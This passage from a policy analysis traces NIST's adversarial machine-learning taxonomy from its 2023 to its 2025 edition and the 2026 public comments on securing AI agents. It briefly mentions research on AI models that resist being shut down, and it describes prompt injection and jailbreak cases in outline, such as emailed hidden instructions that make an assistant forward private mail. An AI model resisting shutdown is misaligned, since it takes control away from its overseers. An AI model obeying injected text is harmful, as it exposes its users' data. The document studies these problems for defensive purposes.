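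The bulletin also describes E2025 as "created with input from industry and academia". The list of authors is enough to make this true, since Fordyce and Anderson now worked for Cisco, which had bought Robust Intelligence, and Oprea was at Northeastern University. The description therefore does not necessarily imply a consultation. In its announcement of 24 March, NIST named industry, academia and two government institutes as partners in developing and maintaining the report, but did not mention public comments.

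Of the two new authors, Maia Hamin worked at the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, and Xander Davies at the UK AI Security Institute. Vassilev and colleagues also thank other staff of both institutes for helping to update the text. Work on the update had probably begun by mid-2024, because its count of AML research papers (more than 11,354 since 2021) dates from that July.

NIST still wanted comments after publication. In slides for a forum on software supply chains in spring 2025, Vassilev repeated the four questions from 2023 almost word for word and gave the same email address. One question had become easier to answer, because NIST had asked in 2023 for defences "likely to withstand the test of time" and Vassilev now asked only for the latest ones. Any replies are as hard to find as the earlier comments.

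### What the revision changed

The chapter on generative AI grew from 15 pages to 21, while the chapter on predictive AI stayed at about 30. The table lists the main changes and any known comments in which people requested them.

| E2023 | E2025 | Known requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Abuse violations" | "Misuse violations", also called "misuse enablement" | None |
| Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attacks, which include direct prompt injection | None |
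| No sections on agents or benchmarks | A short section on each | None |
| No sections on real-world attacks | One on evasion and one on poisoning | None, though SEI asked in 2020 for more on deployed systems |
| A section on open and closed models | No such section | None |
| A section on deserialization | No such section | None, though SEI asked in 2020 how AML fits into the security of whole systems |
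| No index | A numbered index of attacks | None |

"Misuse" has a clearer definition than "abuse" had. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attempt to get around "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use". A criminal who talks a chatbot into writing phishing emails is therefore committing misuse if the developer trained the chatbot to refuse. If the developer set no restrictions, the same request is not an attack in this sense, however harmful the emails are. This is close to SEI's 2020 argument that a security violation exists only relative to a policy. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because any definition based on getting around restrictions requires that restrictions exist.

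The word "misuse" probably came from inside NIST. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, where Hamin worked, released a draft guide called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which E2025 cites. E2025 renamed the abuse category but also added "abuse" to the keywords, where it had not appeared in E2023. Cisco wrote that the previous edition had "added misuse violations", but that edition called them abuse.

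The change to "direct prompting attacks" separates two categories that E2023 had put under one heading. A direct prompting attack is any attack by the system's main user through what they type. It counts as direct prompt injection only if the user's text is added to more trusted instructions, such as those from the company that built the application. Getting a forbidden answer out of a bare model by asking in Morse code is a direct prompting attack but not an injection, because there are no company instructions to override. Telling a bank's chatbot to ignore the bank's instructions is both a direct prompting attack and an injection.

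This distinction is useful, but E2025 does not apply it throughout. The index still uses "Prompt Injection" for the whole category, and the section on defences mostly uses "direct prompt injection". Anyone who wants to adopt the new term has to decide which part to follow.

The sections on real-world attacks support SEI's complaint that a vocabulary drawn from experiments would not suit people who protect working systems. In one case, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation that takes up much of the chapter on evasion. In another, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. A masked face fits poorly with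 E2025's description of adversarial examples as inputs "similar to the original sample". Still, SEI's comments may not have prompted these sections, since E2025 cites published research and news for the cases and the comments were five years old by then.

Vassilev and colleagues removed the section on open and closed models, but they still note that a developer's choice between the two affects what attackers can do. For example, an attacker who has an open model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

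E2025 drops the section on deserialization attacks, in which model files run hidden code, and keeps only the supply chain attacks that exploit "the specific statistical and data-based properties of ML systems". This makes the report's scope more consistent, but readers may overlook the dropped threat. Vassilev evidently still took it seriously, since the 2025 slides list the file formats at risk and cite two published flaws.

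The sections on agents and benchmarks share a single page. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output (for instance, by running a program), and feeds the result back to the model. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it run code or steal data. Vassilev and colleagues write that research on agent security is "still in its early stages". One of the benchmarks they list, AgentDojo, measures how easily text returned by an outside tool can hijack an agent. According to the slides, NIST was collaborating on agents with a project of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, so outside experts could influence the agent material without sending a public comment.

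E2025 also corrects the mistake about stop signs in E2023's introduction. A reader may have pointed it out, or an author may have noticed it.

### The attack index and its errors

The index gives each attack an identifier that begins with "NISTAML". Two-digit numbers mark the broad categories, and three-digit numbers mark the attacks within them. The categories are .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply chain attacks.

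The index lists indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) under availability, integrity and privacy. For example, an attacker might email hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads their mail. The instructions harm availability if they stop the assistant from using its search tool, integrity if they make it give a false summary of a document, and privacy if they make it forward private messages to the attacker. A security team can put the number in a test report, and a reader can use it to find the attack and the defences against it.

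The numbering is not fully systematic, because a number sometimes stands for a technique and sometimes for a technique combined with a category. For example, .015 stands for a technique, though a reader might reasonably take it to be only a kind of .01, an availability attack. Model poisoning has three numbers (.011, .026 and .051), one each for availability, integrity and supply chain. The top level is also mixed, because the first four categories are attackers' goals, while a supply chain is a route of attack.

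Vassilev's slides say that the index "facilitates building compliance-checking products by the Industry", and also mention university courses and a future programming interface. Cisco similarly says that the index makes it easier for outside documents to refer to specific attacks. Neither mentions a request from commenters. The slides also call the report a "foundational standard", a much stronger claim than E2025's own statement that it sets no legal standard. Software that checks compliance needs a complete list, but the index lacks at least two numbers that the text uses, .016 for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection and .017 for one type of those attacks.

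On 3 June 2025, NIST announced that it had identified an error on page x and might update the report in a future revision. Page x, the first page of the index, covers all the attacks on predictive systems and the availability attacks on generative systems, so .016 and .017 would belong there. Their absence may be the error NIST meant, but the text of the correction has not been found. NIST also didn't say whether a reader had reported the error. The corrected file that NIST had uploaded two months earlier dealt only with the authors' affiliations and the text descriptions of figures.

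### The wait for another edition

NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the report every year. Vassilev's slides describe it as "maintained annually" and list a future edition as "e202X". On that schedule, another edition was due by March 2026.

There was no sign of a successor to E2025 by December 2026. NIST's page for E2025 lists none, and NIST (2026) still included E2025 among its AI security resources in slides for a January workshop. An edition published late in the year might not appear in these documents. But the plan was ambitious, since NIST had taken more than a year to produce E2025.

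The searches also found no published criticism of E2025's terms. This is weak evidence that people are satisfied, because the searches were too limited to rule out such criticism, and because practitioners who dislike a term in a voluntary report can use another one instead of criticizing it.

### The 2026 comments on AI agents

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, asked the public to comment by 9 March on how to secure AI agents. NIST accepted comments through a public docket but not by email, and said it would post all relevant comments "without change or redaction".

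The request cites E2025 as an existing resource but does not ask for comments on it. The two also differ in scope. NIST did not want general information about generative AI security, or feedback on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which would have covered part of E2025's misuse category. It did ask about models that pursue the wrong objectives even though nobody has tampered with them, whereas E2025 deals only with attacks. E2025's index has an entry called "Misaligned Outputs", but it refers to outputs an attacker has caused.

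In *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), Wallsten and Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted over 80 substantive filings. The filers they list include Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the trade groups BSA and ITI. Cisco, the employer of two of E2025's authors, also filed this time.

Most filers wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than create a new one, according to Wallsten and Lam. Filers also broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection is the main threat and that defences inside the model are insufficient. Several companies argued for at least one fixed control outside the model, which would block a forbidden action regardless of the model's output. Their argument is compatible with E2025, in which Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model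 reads untrusted material.

Some commenters raised terminology problems similar to those SEI had raised six years earlier. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its authorisation. Lockheed Martin, the AI Policy Network and others asked for shared infrastructure, such as a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on the one for ordinary software. E2025's index would not meet that request, because it assigns numbers to kinds of attack, not to flaws in particular products.

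Other filers focused on subjects the taxonomy covers thinly or leaves out. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, cited research on models that resist being shut down. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, filed a *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). According to Wallsten and Lam, it was one of many filers that wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, called the field "still nascent" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), much as E2025 had a year before.

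None of the filings examined so far is known to discuss AI 100-2 by name. Wallsten and Lam leave it out of their summary of the frameworks that filers cited, which include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Their closing list of links, headed "Frameworks Cited", includes E2025, but they mention it themselves when describing NIST's request, so the entry doesn't show that any filer cited it. With this many filings, some may well discuss the taxonomy in passing, but they would still be answering a question about agents.

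Wallsten and Lam also warn, "Voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect." They expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require it. They were writing about future standards for agents, but AI 100-2, as a taxonomy intended for compliance products, could be treated the same way.

NIST published its own overview of the responses in May 2026, in which Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. Hamin co-wrote both this overview and E2025, so the next edition of the taxonomy could easily reflect what the filers said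 about agents, even though NIST never asked them about the taxonomy.
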